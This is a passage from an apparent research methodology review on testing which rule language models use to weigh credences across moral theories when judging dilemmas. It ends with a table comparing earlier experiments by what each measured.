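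Researchers should also check whether a model's credences in the variants of a theory sum to its credence in the theory itself. If a model gives utilitarianism 40 percent, but gives utilitarianism's variants a total of 65 percent when asked about them separately, neither figure is a reliable credence. The favorite-theory rule is especially sensitive to how researchers split theories into variants.

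A direct test needs to measure models' priorities in several ways, because the priorities they state can differ greatly from the ones their choices suggest. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two models' stated rankings of values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stated rankings were also less consistent. Their Krippendorff's alpha across wordings was 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 for the models' choices across contexts. Expected choiceworthiness allows for some gap between stated and chosen values, but relying on one question format would be unwise.

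The wording can also turn the question into role-play. An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey*, asked five models how they would answer philosophical questions "if you had opinions on them". This avoids refusals, but the answers may express the views of an imagined philosopher, and they give positions without probabilities.

It is debatable whether models have credences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) treats claims about a model's credences as claims about mental states that help cause its behavior, as credences do in people, and asks whether such states exist. A test of the aggregation rules can start with the weaker assumption that a model's reported credences help predict its verdicts.

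*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's actions still correlate with the truth after controlling for its stated probability. If they do, the actions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. This test works for factual questions, but nobody can run it on moral credences because no experiment can reveal which moral theory is true.

### Asking what each theory recommends

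Next, the researchers would have the model rate the actions in each dilemma once under each theory, each time in a new conversation. To keep the ratings comparable across dilemmas, every prompt could include the same two reference acts. In the Kantian ratings, for example, breaking a trivial promise could always count as −1 and murder as −100, if the model accepts that ratio. This would fix the scale within each theory but not the exchange rate between theories. For that, the researchers could either use a normalized scale or estimate one rate for each pair of theories from a set of practice dilemmas.

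The model may not interpret a theory consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each model three related questions about a scenario from the standpoint of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, translated the answers into logical statements, and checked them for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78 percent in the worst case.

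A rate of 78 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because each scenario yields only three comparisons and the rate may mean seven contradictions out of nine. The questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, and a theory can give different answers to different questions. Still, if a model's utilitarian score for an action changes with the wording, a rule could make wrong predictions even though the model follows it. Repeating each rating in several wordings would show how large this error is.

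The model may be unable to provide a value. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) studies a related case, in which the evidence supports a probability but the right action can't be determined because a utility is missing. Likewise, expected choiceworthiness may give no prediction for a dilemma if a theory's value is missing, and guessing the value would add another adjustable number.

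### Collecting the verdicts

Once the researchers have the credences and values, they can calculate each rule's recommendations and select the dilemmas on which those recommendations differ. They should do this before collecting any verdicts, so that they can't choose dilemmas because the verdicts fit a particular rule.

The verdicts should come from new conversations that don't mention moral theories and that present the options in both orders and in several wordings. However, the credences a model reports in one conversation may differ from those that influence its verdict in another. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning, split the conversation into branches, and measured its beliefs in each, finding that beliefs can change meaningfully during reasoning. Researchers could estimate the difference by letting a model reason about a dilemma, then asking for its verdict in one branch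 and its credences in another.

The model should also be able to decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of dilemmas, left them out when ranking the model's values, and reported how often they occurred. "Equal" is useful for testing the rules because a model that maximizes expected choiceworthiness should give this answer mostly when the actions have nearly the same expected value. "Depends" is harder to use because the model may give it when it is uncertain about the facts.

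### Predicting unseen dilemmas

To compare the rules fairly, the researchers would need to allow for noise in the same way for each. If S(a) is the score that a rule gives action a, the noise formula from the MoralChoice section, extended to any number of actions, is

P(a) = exp(S(a) / τ) / Σ exp(S(b) / τ), summed over all available actions b.

Depending on the rule, S(a) would be the action's expected choiceworthiness, its Borda count, the total credence in the theories that favor it, or its value under the theory with the highest credence. The researchers would use half of the dilemmas to estimate τ for each rule, along with one correction for position bias and any exchange rates between theories. They would then keep these estimates fixed and predict the model's verdicts on the other half.

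The average of −log₂ P over the model's actual verdicts measures how wrong the predictions were. Lower is better, and giving each of two actions a 50% chance scores 1 bit. Testing on unseen dilemmas penalizes a rule that fits the first half well only because it has more adjustable numbers.

A baseline that uses no moral theories is just as important. It could predict verdicts from the number of people helped, whether an option requires the model to intervene, and the length of each description. Without this baseline, a rule might seem to succeed only because it usually favors saving more people. If the baseline predicted verdicts equally well, the rule's success would not be evidence that the model weighs theories.

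The researchers could also keep the theories' values but assign the credences to the wrong theories. If the predictions didn't get worse, the reported credences would have contributed nothing to their accuracy.

A positive control would show whether the method works. Researchers could give a model explicit credences and values, instruct it to follow a particular rule, and check whether the analysis identifies that rule from the verdicts. If the analysis can't, its failure to identify a rule in an uninstructed model would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't follow one.

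Changing a model's credences and checking whether its verdicts change as a rule predicts would give stronger evidence than prediction alone. Suppose an argument for deontology raises the model's credence in it from 0.45 to 0.55, with utilitarianism as the only alternative. Verdicts should then switch in every dilemma where the two theories disagree if the model follows the favorite-theory rule, but only where the two options had nearly equal expected choiceworthiness if it maximizes expected choiceworthiness. The argument could also influence the verdicts directly, so it shouldn't mention any of the test dilemmas or recommend a type of action.

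### What the existing experiments measured

In the table, "set" means the researchers chose the numbers. "None" in the last column means the results couldn't show which aggregation rule a language model follows.

| Experiment | Credences in theories | Values under each theory | Verdicts | Rules it could separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | No | No | Yes | None |
| Sauter and Schirmer | No | No | Yes | Noisy maximizing from random choice of theory, weakly |
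| Kwon and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with token probabilities | None |
| Dillion and colleagues | No, only confidence in ratings | No | Ratings of acts | None |
| Wu and Deng | No, only certainty about answers | No | Yes | None |
| Oh and Demberg | No | No | Yes | None |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | No | No | Yes | Can count against random choice of theory with fixed credences |
| Seror | No | No | Choices among sets of survey answers | None |
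| Mazeika and colleagues | No | No | Choices between outcomes | Majority voting from rules that never produce cycles, weakly |
| Chawla and colleagues | No | No | Yes | One noisy ranking from a random draw among several |
| Wasson and colleagues | No | No | Yes | One noisy ranking from a random draw among several |
| Samway and colleagues | No, only shares of cited reasons | No | Yes | None |
| Chiu and colleagues | No | Partly, as answers on behalf of five theories | Yes, on other dilemmas | None |
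| Kilov and colleagues | No, only weights on features | No | Yes | None |
| Moore and colleagues | Set, as group sizes | Set, as benefits to groups | Yes | Adding from multiplying, for groups of people |
| Choi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | None |
| Libert and colleagues | No | No | Yes, at five levels of stakes | None |
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Set | Set | Yes, from agents trained to follow a rule | None |
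| Martinho and colleagues | Class shares among people | Estimated from people's choices | People's choices | None |
| Takeshita and colleagues | Set | Yes, from a model trained on each theory | Calculated with the rule | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | No | Yes, one score per dilemma | No | None |
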